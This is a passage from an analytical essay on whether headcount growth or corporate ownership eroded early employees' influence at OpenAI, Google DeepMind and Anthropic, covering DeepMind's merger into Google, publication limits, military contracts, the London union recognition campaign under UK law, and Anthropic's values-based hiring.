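French-Owen had noticed OpenAI hiring more senior leaders from outside, which he generally welcomed. In 2026 several of them left, and Brockman, a co-founder, took over much of their work. He ran the product organisation while Simo was on medical leave, then took formal charge of product strategy, telling staff in a memo quoted in The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams* that the company would pursue "maximum focus". When Simo gave up her post in July, he shared her responsibilities with Kwon and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, according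 to The Next Web's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*.

The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that Brockman phoned the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, in August to tell her that her time at the company was ending. She had been in the job for eight months. OpenAI replaced her with Dali Rajic, a former president of the security company Wiz, so it was still recruiting outsiders. But speakers on the podcast *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* said that the company had four arms and that Brockman controlled all of them.

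Brockman, a founder, increased his share of influence while OpenAI was larger than ever, so growth doesn't simply spread influence more thinly. He could do this because his authority came from his position and his relationship with Altman, which most early employees don't have.

Employees' freedom to take initiative also didn't extend to the most important decisions. When employees raised concerns about OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon, Altman told them they might have opinions about particular military operations, but "You don't get to weigh in on that". The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes the remark from a New Yorker profile. An engineer could start a new product without permission and still have no say over how a customer used it. Growth probably didn't create this limit, since Amodei and his colleagues had run into it in 2020, when OpenAI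 was still small.

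## How DeepMind went from a London laboratory to a division of Google

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, little more than three years after starting it, so Google has owned it for most of its history. The laboratory later grew both by hiring and by absorbing Google Brain and several product teams from within Google. Over the same years, its early employees lost much of their freedom to choose what to work on and what to publish. Those losses should have followed the growth if new colleagues had reduced their influence, but could have come at any time if the cause was Google's ownership.

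### What the founders obtained in 2014

Press reports put the price at between $500 million and $650 million. DeepMind wasn't short of money, Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article based on 25 mostly anonymous sources. But Hassabis wanted Google's cash and computing power, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would let DeepMind operate separately from Google.

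*Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported the new ethics board on the day the sale became known, and Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* described the board as a condition of the deal. According to later press reports, the founders also got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes. Hassabis has told The Verge that the agreement also provided for DeepMind to research general AI.

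Hodson revealed that the board was based on a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. The contract gave the board control of any core AGI technology that DeepMind built, and all three founders reportedly had seats. One of Hodson's sources considered the contract a solid legal protection. Outsiders couldn't check whether it was, because DeepMind wouldn't name the board's members or say what they discussed. When The Guardian asked about the board in January 2016, Hassabis replied that it was internal and dealt with confidential matters.

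Even if the contract was as strong as the source claimed, it protected a technology that didn't exist yet. It didn't obviously limit Google's power over DeepMind's budget, managers or everyday products.

The founders also had informal bargaining power. Many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, as Hodson observed, and Google would rather have them work for him than for Facebook or Apple. Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, was sympathetic. But DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, so it depended on its owner to keep funding it.

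In November 2018, Google created a health division, which took over the team behind DeepMind's app for hospitals. The independent panel that Mustafa Suleyman had set up to review DeepMind's health work closed after the transfer. DeepMind was still much smaller than it later became.

### The talks that ended in 2021

For several years, DeepMind's leaders sought legal independence because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes their proposals, which included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Google ended the talks in late April 2021, reportedly saying that independence made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. Instead, an ethics board consisting mostly of Google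 executives would review the laboratory's work.

Headcount can't explain this defeat. DeepMind had about 1,567 staff a year later, though the evidence for that figure is weak, and there is no sign that newer colleagues opposed independence. The founders and senior managers asked for it, and they had as much standing inside the laboratory as anyone. Google negotiated with them for years, so they must have had some bargaining power, but as the owner it could still refuse.

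### The merger with Google Brain

ChatGPT gave Google a reason to end DeepMind's separation. Google declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared for its search business. In February 2023, Alphabet said it would stop listing DeepMind under "Other Bets", its category for ventures with less immediate impact, and count it among its corporate costs. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, connect this change with the closer integration that followed. Google merged DeepMind with its Brain research group in April 2023.

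Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued in *Google DeepMind*, a joint post with Hassabis, that a single team backed by Google's computing resources would make much faster progress. In a note to his own staff, reproduced in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis said they needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions. He also promised them products that would improve the lives of billions of people.

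DeepMind's early leaders initially gained authority from the merger with Google Brain. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined division, while Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist and stopped managing large teams. Five people were to choose the members of a new scientific board, and three of them (Hassabis, Legg and Koray Kavukcuoglu) came from DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu would lead the board.

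Many of the researchers below them had a different experience. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a former engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This is one person's account of many people's motives, but it fits the mission Google had publicly announced for the merged division.

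### Product teams move in

The division took on more product work over the next two years. Google moved the Gemini app team into it in October 2024 and the teams that serve outside developers in early 2025. These transfers brought in people who had always worked on products, so early DeepMind researchers became a smaller share of the staff. But Google could have asked those researchers to work on Gemini without transferring anyone.

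In June 2025, Pichai, Google's chief executive, also made Kavukcuoglu the company's chief AI architect. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reports that he would move from London to California and report directly to Pichai, while still reporting to Hassabis as DeepMind's chief technology officer. Pichai set up this arrangement more than a year before Hassabis gave up day-to-day management.

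### Tighter rules on publication

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI work. Researchers found it harder to publish anything that might help a competitor or reveal a weakness in Google's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

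DeepMind was already restricting publication by 2019, when some researchers complained to Hodson about the layers of internal approval they needed before submitting a paper. Its main worry then was that news of progress towards AGI would frighten the public. By 2025 it was also protecting commercial secrets. That commercial motive is enough to explain the embargo without any growth in headcount, as it is for OpenAI's secrecy over GPT-4.

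Tom Hurd, the founder of the data company Zeki, told Nolan that DeepMind became less able to attract and keep researchers as the rules tightened. The timing suggests the rules may have contributed, but rivals were also offering very large pay packages in the same period.

### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018, after a backlash over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google pledged in its AI principles not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. The removal angered many DeepMind engineers, according to Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

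Staff pressure helped to win the pledge in 2018, when Google employed tens of thousands of people, far more than DeepMind has ever had. The later reversal therefore doesn't by itself show that large workforces are powerless. By 2025, Google faced stronger competition, and governments had become more interested in buying AI.

Hassabis and another executive signed the blog post announcing the new principles. The post argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. If the founders did secure a ban on military use in 2014, one of them was now publicly defending a looser policy. Early employees who keep their influence may not use it to protect the original rules.

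The new wording had practical consequences in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Staff petitions and a union campaign followed. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June after months of internal advocacy. Despite the layers of management, he had been able to reach the top of the organisation and ask Dean for help, but Google kept the contract.

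### August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis gave up daily control of the division he had led since its creation. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice-president, reporting to Pichai, but without the title of chief executive. Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities include Gemini, frontier research, and the app and developer teams, according to the memos by Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

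Dean's departure became public the same day. He was leaving with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific experiments. Google became a founding investor, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves weren't connected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

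Google presented Hassabis's new job as a promotion that would let him work on the questions he cared about most. He wrote in his memo that he wanted time "to focus on the big picture". But three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and one said the company had been shifting reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google denied that power was moving. It said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that the division would keep its own leadership and its research autonomy.

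Kavukcuoglu's dual reporting line since 2025 supports the engineers' account of a gradual change. It also supports Peers's argument in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the announcement didn't mean much because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind from day to day. Hassabis implied as much in his memo, writing that Gemini had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". On this view, the August 2026 change made an existing arrangement official. The loss of a separate chief executive still matters, because staff who disagree with Pichai no longer have a founder in that post to argue for them.

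Kavukcuoglu is an early employee. He joined DeepMind in 2012, before the sale, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Someone from the original laboratory still runs the division, so the change doesn't look like newcomers replacing the old staff.

Soon afterwards, Google made another change that affected safety work more directly. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a team of about 90 people responsible for AI responsibility would leave DeepMind in early September and join the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. The transfer didn't shrink the team but put it under different management, and some employees feared that it would become less independent and worse at finding risks in new models. The team made up about 1.6% of DeepMind's staff,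 based on the last credible headcount of 5,600.

### Missed deadlines and long hours

The leadership change came during a bad year for Google's models. At its conference in May, the company had promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but it missed that date and another in mid-July. Engineers told Nolan that Google had neglected coding the previous summer because it was preoccupied with protecting search and competing with ChatGPT. One described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said such constant pressure burns people out.

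Nolan spoke to only three current employees and one former employee for the article, too few to show how common burnout was. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in coding, and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work. The engineers blamed the pressure on competition and management's priorities, not headcount. Google was already large when Gemini 3 beat its rivals in late 2025, though a large division may be slower to change direction.

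Morale had apparently recovered by November 2026. Google had released four new Gemini models, which competed with Anthropic's for the top places in industry rankings. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. Gemini researchers pinned the report to their desks as motivation, according to Morris in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* interview with Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu said the company had made the necessary investments six or seven months earlier. That would have been in April or May, while Hassabis was still chief executive, so the new reporting line can't fully explain the improvement.

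### Hires for each departure

Nolan reports, citing Zeki's figures, that DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki used public information about 20,900 people at ten companies. It counted research scientists, engineers and similar technical staff, but left out managers, executives, interns, customer-facing employees and people in non-technical jobs. The ratio therefore doesn't cover the division's whole workforce, and it may miss people with little public information about their careers.

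| Lab | Hires per departure | Period | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |

Slower hiring alone could explain the fall in the ratio of hires to departures, even if people were leaving at the same rate as before. If a laboratory loses a fraction *a* of its staff each year and grows by a fraction *g*, it makes roughly 1 + *g*/*a* hires for each departure. At DeepMind's usual attrition of about 12% a year, a ratio of 2 means the technical staff is still growing by 12% a year, while a ratio of 12 would require growth of about 132%. The table shows the same effect, since the fastest-growing laboratory has the highest ratio.

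The starting ratio of 12 may also be too high. Google Brain joined DeepMind in April 2023, in the second quarter, and Zeki may have counted some of Brain's researchers as new hires when they changed their profiles. The 2026 figure is provisional because Zeki compiled its data in August, about halfway through the third quarter.

Zeki also found that 13 of the 29 authors named on the 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had left. At DeepMind's usual attrition, about 13 people would leave a group that size within five years. Those who left included some of the group's best-known members, such as John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for the work and joined Anthropic in June 2026.

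In July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the paper's original authors over the previous year, some to scientific projects such as genomics and nuclear fusion and others to work related to Gemini. These reassignments may be better evidence about influence than departures are, because a researcher can keep a job and still lose the project that made it attractive.

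Of the technical staff who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These companies also build commercial AI products, so wanting to avoid product work can't explain most of those moves. Employees mentioned large pay offers and the chance to own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. Google responded by giving some staff large retention bonuses, which suggests that individual researchers still had bargaining power, at least over their pay.

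### Google's case for one organisation

Google can argue that independence would have left DeepMind's researchers with less influence over AI. Training a leading model requires enormous computing power, and in 2017 DeepMind already cost far more than it earned. Two laboratories inside Google would have had to divide its chips and experts. According to CCStartup (2026), Hassabis has said that the merged division also had to recover the habits of a start-up.

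The merger also let researchers reach far more people. By August 2026, the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, according to Pichai and Hassabis. A safety improvement in Gemini can affect all of them, while an improvement to a Go-playing system could not. Google's later progress also supports the case for the merger, since Gemini 3 was good enough in late 2025 to prompt OpenAI's own "code red".

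The delays of 2026 show that unification didn't guarantee success, but not that two separate laboratories would have done better. The need for computing power also doesn't justify every restriction. Google could have pooled its chips and still kept the pledge on weapons, or given an outside board the power to review DeepMind's work.

### More colleagues or one owner

Most of the evidence suggests that Google's ownership, more than headcount growth, reduced the early employees' influence. DeepMind's leaders lost control of its health work in 2018 and failed to win independence in 2021, before the merger made the laboratory much larger. Much of the later growth came from Google's decisions to combine the laboratories and transfer the product teams. Even where newcomers did dilute the early employees' influence, those employees hadn't been able to choose whether the newcomers came.

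Google had owned DeepMind for nine years before competition gave it a reason to merge the laboratories. For much of that period it interfered little, probably because it didn't need the researchers' work for its main products. Once ChatGPT threatened search, Google needed that work, and it merged the laboratories within five months.

Growth still plausibly mattered. In 2019, Hassabis's power rested partly on the loyalty of a few hundred experts who might have followed him elsewhere. After the merger, many of the division's staff had never worked for the independent DeepMind and had less reason to follow him. One engineer told Nolan he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office, whereas Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was there working on the models. But the original staff's loyalty hadn't been enough to win independence in 2021, when they still made up the whole laboratory.

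Individuals can also keep their influence as a company grows. In a farewell post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable (2026), Dean wrote that Google had grown from 25 people to more than 190,000 during his 27 years there. He was still its chief scientist when he left. By 2023 he had kept his influence through more than two decades of hiring. He lost direct control of large teams that year because Pichai reorganised the research groups.

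Growth may have made it easier for Google to replace even its best researchers. Between June and August 2026 it lost Jumper, Dean, Vinyals and Noam Shazeer, who had jointly led Gemini, and by November its models were back near the top of the rankings. A laboratory of a few hundred people might not have recovered so quickly. But some of those who left had probably worked on the new models before leaving, so later models will be a better test of how well Google can do without them.

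## The union campaign at Google DeepMind's London office

DeepMind's founders failed to win independence from Google, and employees who objected to Google's military contracts were also unsuccessful. Since 2025, some of the London staff have tried to gain more influence by unionising. In November 2026, two unions applied on their behalf to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent tribunal that can require a British employer to negotiate with a union. Staff expected a ballot to follow, but it had not taken place by 1 December.

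The campaign is a good test of whether a large workforce can act together. The law defines who may vote, so a ballot would give an exact participation rate, whereas the rates for most staff letters are rough estimates.

### From a staff letter to a union drive

In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the division according to press reports, signed a letter asking its leaders to end military use of its technology. They also asked DeepMind to investigate whether armed forces and weapons manufacturers were using Google's cloud services and to set up a new body to prevent such use, but Google kept its contracts.

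In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, an anonymous DeepMind software developer said that the leadership had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each, and that staff who raised the subject at company meetings got "non-answers". More forceful protest was risky because Google had dismissed 28 employees in 2024 who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military.

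The union drive began in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. By late April, about 300 London staff had sought to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), according to press reports.

The CWU and another union, Unite, also campaigned for recognition across Google's British business. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists grievances more typical of a workplace dispute: the layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and how Google handled pay, appraisals and discipline. The two unions also applied to the Central Arbitration Committee for recognition at Google UK, according to the committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025). That application can't have succeeded, because Google said in May 2026 that neither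 DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union.

### A vote of union members

In spring 2026, the CWU asked its members at DeepMind whether to seek recognition, and 98% voted in favour. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) dates the vote to May, but Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* dates it to April.

The 98% is a share of union members, not of DeepMind's staff. Some outlets missed the difference, including Semafor, which ran the headline *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026). Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* quotes a Google DeepMind spokesperson's reply that "there has been no vote to unionise". That was correct, since most staff had not had a chance to vote.

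The CWU has published neither its membership at DeepMind nor the turnout, so it is unclear how many votes the 98% result represents. If all 300 people who sought to join in 2025 had become members and voted, 98% would be 294 people, about a quarter of an office of 1,200. If only half of them had voted, it would be 147 people, or 12%. The New Arab's *UK-based Google AI workers launch union bid over use of tech* (2026) attributes the letter that followed to "scores of employees", which suggests that the active group was fairly small.

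The high percentage isn't surprising, because people who join a union that their employer doesn't recognise usually want recognition. The number of members would be much more informative. The November application gives a rough minimum, since the CAC can't accept a case unless at least 10% of the workers concerned are members. The unions must therefore have believed they had at least 100 to 120 members.

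### The Pentagon deal and the staff's demands

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter that spring opposing the company's agreement to let the US military use its AI for classified work. Under the agreement, the Pentagon isn't supposed to use the technology for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Engadget notes that Google has no right to veto the government's decisions about how to use it.

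In its defence, Google said it was supporting national security alongside other leading AI companies. It also said it remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight.

The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026) reports that about 4,000 employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, when Google had less than half its present workforce, and that the company gave up the contract. Far fewer employees signed the 2026 letter, and Google kept the contract in dispute.

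| Action | People who took part | Group they came from | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of May 2024 | Nearly 200 | DeepMind staff worldwide | About 5% |
| Seeking to join the CWU, by April 2025 | About 300 | DeepMind's London staff | About 25%, if 1,200 could have joined |
| Open letter of spring 2026 | Over 600 | Google staff worldwide | About 0.3% of 190,000 |
| Members' vote of spring 2026 | Not published | CWU members at DeepMind | Not published |

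The groups are too different for these rates to show that enthusiasm rose and then collapsed. Most of Google's 190,000 employees don't develop AI models and may never have seen the 2026 letter.

The London campaigners had four main demands, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US armed forces from using its AI, restore its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, create an independent ethics oversight body, and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

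An ethics body is close to what DeepMind's founders negotiated in 2014, when they could still refuse to sell the company. Employees can only refuse to work, and the campaigners have discussed doing so through "research strikes", in which staff around the world would stop work likely to improve core products such as Gemini.

A research strike would delay future versions of the Gemini app but wouldn't shut it down, so the harm to Google would depend more on who took part than on how many did. Ten people who understood a crucial part of the next model might cause a longer delay than 200 who didn't. No such strike had been reported by December 2026, and one of the campaign's former supporters said that staff weren't close to striking.

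### Google's reply

On 5 May 2026, the CWU wrote to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, asking the company to recognise both unions voluntarily. Google had ten working days to reply. It refused on 19 May, apparently the last day allowed, but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). The company said it valued direct dialogue with its employees and that meeting through Acas was the standard next step.

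The unions had good reason to agree, because a union that rejects an employer's proposal to involve Acas, or doesn't answer it within ten working days, can't apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), according to the notes in its *Application under Part 1 of Schedule A1* (2026). The law allowed 20 working days for the talks, so without an extension they would have ended in mid-June. The unions applied to the CAC almost five months after that.

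Each side blames the other for the lack of agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, told WIRED that management had treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff who opposed a union as well as those who wanted one.

In the meantime, Google reached an agreement with a different union, Prospect. *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Prospect may hold sessions in Google's British offices and contact staff electronically. Google said it had made the agreement to comply with new rules on union access, which had taken effect on 30 October. The agreement doesn't cover DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, and it doesn't oblige Google to negotiate with Prospect.

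Google seems more willing to make concessions over its employment contracts. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had supported the union, resigned over military work and made public a clause that bars employees for life from criticising DeepMind. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company is now considering changing the clause, including in existing contracts. Steinhorn writes for a newsletter sympathetic to unions and relies on Liguori and two anonymous employees, so the account is one-sided. If it is accurate, one resignation and the publicity around it achieved something that the petitions hadn't.

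### A ballot requested but not held

The spring vote of CWU members, which headlines described as staff "voting to unionise", had no legal force. On 12 November, the unions applied to the CAC to confirm that they have enough support for an official ballot. In an email that day, the organisers urged all UK staff to take part in the ballot, which they expected in the coming months. Steinhorn still called the ballot "upcoming" on 1 December, and no report by then showed that the CAC had ordered one.

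Reports also differ on how many people the unions would represent. The CWU and Computer Weekly gave a minimum of about 1,000 in May, and Steinhorn gave 1,200 in December. Both could be right, since the first figure is a minimum. Or 1,200 could be the whole office and 1,000 the part of it that the unions want to represent. Bot Mutiny supports the second explanation, describing the group as roughly 1,000 people in "product-focused roles". If that is accurate, some researchers, possibly including those who work on safety, might not get a vote.

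### How a union wins recognition

Britain's procedure comes from a 1992 law that the Employment Rights Act 2025 amended. The main changes took effect on 6 April 2026, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *Simplification of the trade union recognition process*. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition* explains the rules for applications received from 30 October, which include the one for DeepMind. The main steps are:

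1. The union writes to the employer and identifies the bargaining unit, meaning the group of workers it wants to represent. The employer has ten working days to answer. If it refuses but offers talks, the two sides have another 20 working days, which they can agree to extend.
2. If the talks fail, the union applies to the CAC. At least 10% of the workers in the unit must be members, and unions that apply together must show that they will cooperate.
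3. The employer has five working days to respond and to list everyone who was in the unit on the day the application arrived.
4. The CAC decides whether to accept the application. If the two sides disagree about the unit, it decides who belongs in it.
5. If more than half of the unit are union members, the CAC may order recognition without a ballot. If it holds a ballot, the union needs a majority of the votes cast.
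6. After recognition, the two sides agree on a procedure for bargaining. If they can't, the CAC imposes one that is legally enforceable.

The application puts DeepMind's campaign between steps 2 and 4. In one of the first cases under the April rules, a union at a rail company applied for recognition on 22 April and won it on 3 September, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026). At the same pace, the DeepMind case would end in late March 2027, but a larger and more contested case could easily take longer.

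The reform removed two requirements for union recognition, as the committee confirmed in *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). A union previously had to show that most of the unit was likely to support recognition, for example with a petition. It also needed votes in favour from at least 40% of the whole unit, as Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains. In a unit of 1,200, that meant at least 480 votes.

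| Turnout | Votes cast | Votes needed now | Votes needed before April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 360 | 181 | 480, so the union couldn't win |
| 50% | 600 | 301 | 480 |
| 80% | 960 | 481 | 481 |
| 100% | 1,200 | 601 | 601 |

If half the unit votes, the union now needs 301 votes, or 25% of the unit. Under the old rule it would have needed 480 of the 600 votes cast, or 80%. The organisers hope more than half will vote, but the law sets no minimum turnout.

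Abstentions used to help the employer unless turnout was high, but now they help neither side. Headcount growth should therefore be less of an obstacle to a union than it used to be. A lab may hire hundreds of people who have no opinion about its military contracts, but they can no longer block a union by not voting.

The law also now stops an employer from defeating an application by hiring more people after the CAC receives it. Those recruits can't vote and don't count towards the size of the unit, according to Thompsons' *Trade Union Recognition*, a guide from a law firm that acts for unions. Suppose a unit of 1,200 has 130 union members, or 10.8%. If 200 new recruits who didn't join the union were counted, the share would fall to 9.3%, below the 10% threshold. The government can also reduce the threshold to as little as 2%, which would be 24 people in a unit of 1,200.

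People hired before the application still count. A union that loses can't apply again for substantially the same unit until three years after the CAC accepted its previous application. If the London office grew by 12% a year, 1,200 people would become nearly 1,700 in that time, and all the newcomers could vote.

### Pay, hours and holidays

A recognised union would have the right to negotiate about pay, hours and holidays, and Google would have to consult it about training. The union would have no legal right to negotiate about Google's customers, and even if it won every vote in the bargaining unit, it couldn't use this procedure to make Google cancel a Pentagon contract or create an ethics body.

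Google relies on this limit. Employees told Steinhorn that management first argued that unions were undemocratic and now argues that bargaining can't cover which contracts and technologies staff work on. The unions had expected this objection. During the earlier campaign, Unite answered questions from Google staff, including whether recognition for pay, hours and holidays alone is "too limiting".

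The organisers' most realistic demand is probably the right to refuse certain work, because it concerns employees' own duties. For example, an employee could decline to work on a system for choosing military targets, but the union wouldn't gain control over Google's sales. Google could agree to this right voluntarily, but the statutory procedure wouldn't force the company to discuss it.

British law protects strikers only when their dispute is mainly about matters such as their own employment conditions or duties. A research strike aimed purely at Google's relationship with Israel might not be protected, while a strike over the right to refuse work would have a better chance. A union would probably have to turn an ethical objection into an employment demand before it could safely call a strike.

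Recognition would still give staff lasting authority, which OpenAI's employees didn't gain in 2023. A recognised union could make Google negotiate year after year, though only on a narrow range of subjects. It would also give staff who object to military work a permanent organisation. Semafor suggested that a union could embarrass Google even without legal power over the company's contracts.

The union's influence would depend largely on how many people joined. The law firm Osborne Clarke cautions that it isn't yet clear how effective recognition will be where few workers are members. A union that won with 301 votes in a unit of 1,200 would have the same right to negotiate as one that won with 900, but its threat of a strike would be much less believable.

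### One office in a worldwide division

The size of the London office makes the campaign easier in some ways. An office of 1,200 is more likely than a small one to include a few people willing to organise a union, the group Oliver and Marwell call the critical mass, and those people can find each other more easily because everyone is in one city.

The proposed unit is more than ten times the average size in CAC applications in the year to March 2025, which was 93 workers, according to Osborne Clarke. But it is small compared with Google UK, which has about 7,000 employees, including DeepMind's. A unit covering all of them would need 700 union members to reach the 10% threshold, while a unit of 1,200 would need 120. The unions' earlier campaign invited anyone at Google UK to sign Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, because the unions had to show majority support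 at the time. In a single unit of 7,000, that would have required more than 3,500 supporters.

The choice of bargaining unit may therefore matter as much as the opinions of the staff in it. If Google persuaded the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) that DeepMind's staff belonged in a larger group, the unions' supporters could be outnumbered without Google hiring anyone. The unions have reason to be optimistic, since the CAC chose the union's proposed unit in 9 of the 13 disputes it decided in a year, according to its *CAC Annual Report 2025-26*.

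The procedure also reduces the problem of people waiting for others to act first. Someone who signs an open letter can be one of only a few names, and the 2024 dismissals gave Google's staff a reason to avoid that. But a recognition ballot is secret, and CAC staff check union membership confidentially. An employee with a high threshold in Granovetter's sense, who would act only after many others had, can vote for the union without knowing how many colleagues will do the same. Two of the organisers, who remain anonymous, told Steinhorn that a Serbian student movement without visible leaders had inspired them.

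Google has an advantage because most of DeepMind's staff work outside London. A unit of 1,200 would be about 21% of DeepMind's last credible headcount of 5,600, and Revelio Labs estimates that more than half of the division works in North America, where British recognition wouldn't apply. If the whole London unit stopped improving Gemini, nearly 80% of the division could carry on. Google could also assign military work to other offices or, as Semafor suggests, slow its investment in Britain.

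The organisers think scarce skills make up for this. They told Steinhorn that Google would struggle to replace London's researchers, and that DeepMind worries about losing people and hasn't laid anyone off for years. Google's retention bonuses partly support this view, but its models recovered in 2026 despite several prominent departures, so London's staff might have less bargaining power than they think.

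Two employees who explained why they joined the union blamed DeepMind's leadership for abandoning its principles, and neither blamed newer colleagues. The developer who spoke to The National said that people who had joined to benefit humanity felt "betrayed", and another employee told WIRED that DeepMind had made "a big deal" of its principles and red lines when they were hired. These accounts don't fit the idea that growth is the main problem, but two interviews aren't enough to establish the views of 1,200 people, and neither the unions nor Google has published how long the campaign's supporters have worked there.

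## How Anthropic hired and allotted votes while growing to 5,300 staff

Anthropic has given its employees a formal say without any known campaign by staff, while DeepMind's London staff are trying to win a legal right to negotiate that Google won't grant voluntarily. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it created a class of stock that lets employees vote on a few corporate questions. It also seems to have tried harder than the other two labs to recruit people who share its founders' views. Most of its staff in September 2026 had joined within the previous year, so its early employees needed such protection for their influence more than most.

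### Interviews about values

Anthropic interviews candidates about their values as well as their skills. In November 2024, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he preferred a team of 100 people, all talented and committed to the company's mission, to a team of 1,000 that contains 200 such people. He reasoned that people set a higher standard when everyone around them is equally able and dedicated. He said Anthropic had slowed its hiring after growing quickly that year, and that he wanted to be much more careful once it reached about a thousand employees.

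Its headcount rose more than fivefold in the twenty-one months after the end of that year, so the slowdown didn't last.

When Meta was offering AI researchers enormous sums in the summer of 2025, Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that Anthropic assigned each employee a level and didn't negotiate pay, because special deals would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues. Early employees can't easily use a rival's offer to win concessions. The policy may still help preserve the culture, if those who leave for a much larger salary care least about the mission.

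Anthropic presents its culture to investors as an advantage. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a draft of the prospectus that described a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment" in which safety and technical progress support each other. Newmoney's Greek-language article *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic also warned investors that competition, the loss of senior staff or very rapid growth could pull it away from its mission and damage that culture. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that the founders expect this to happen.

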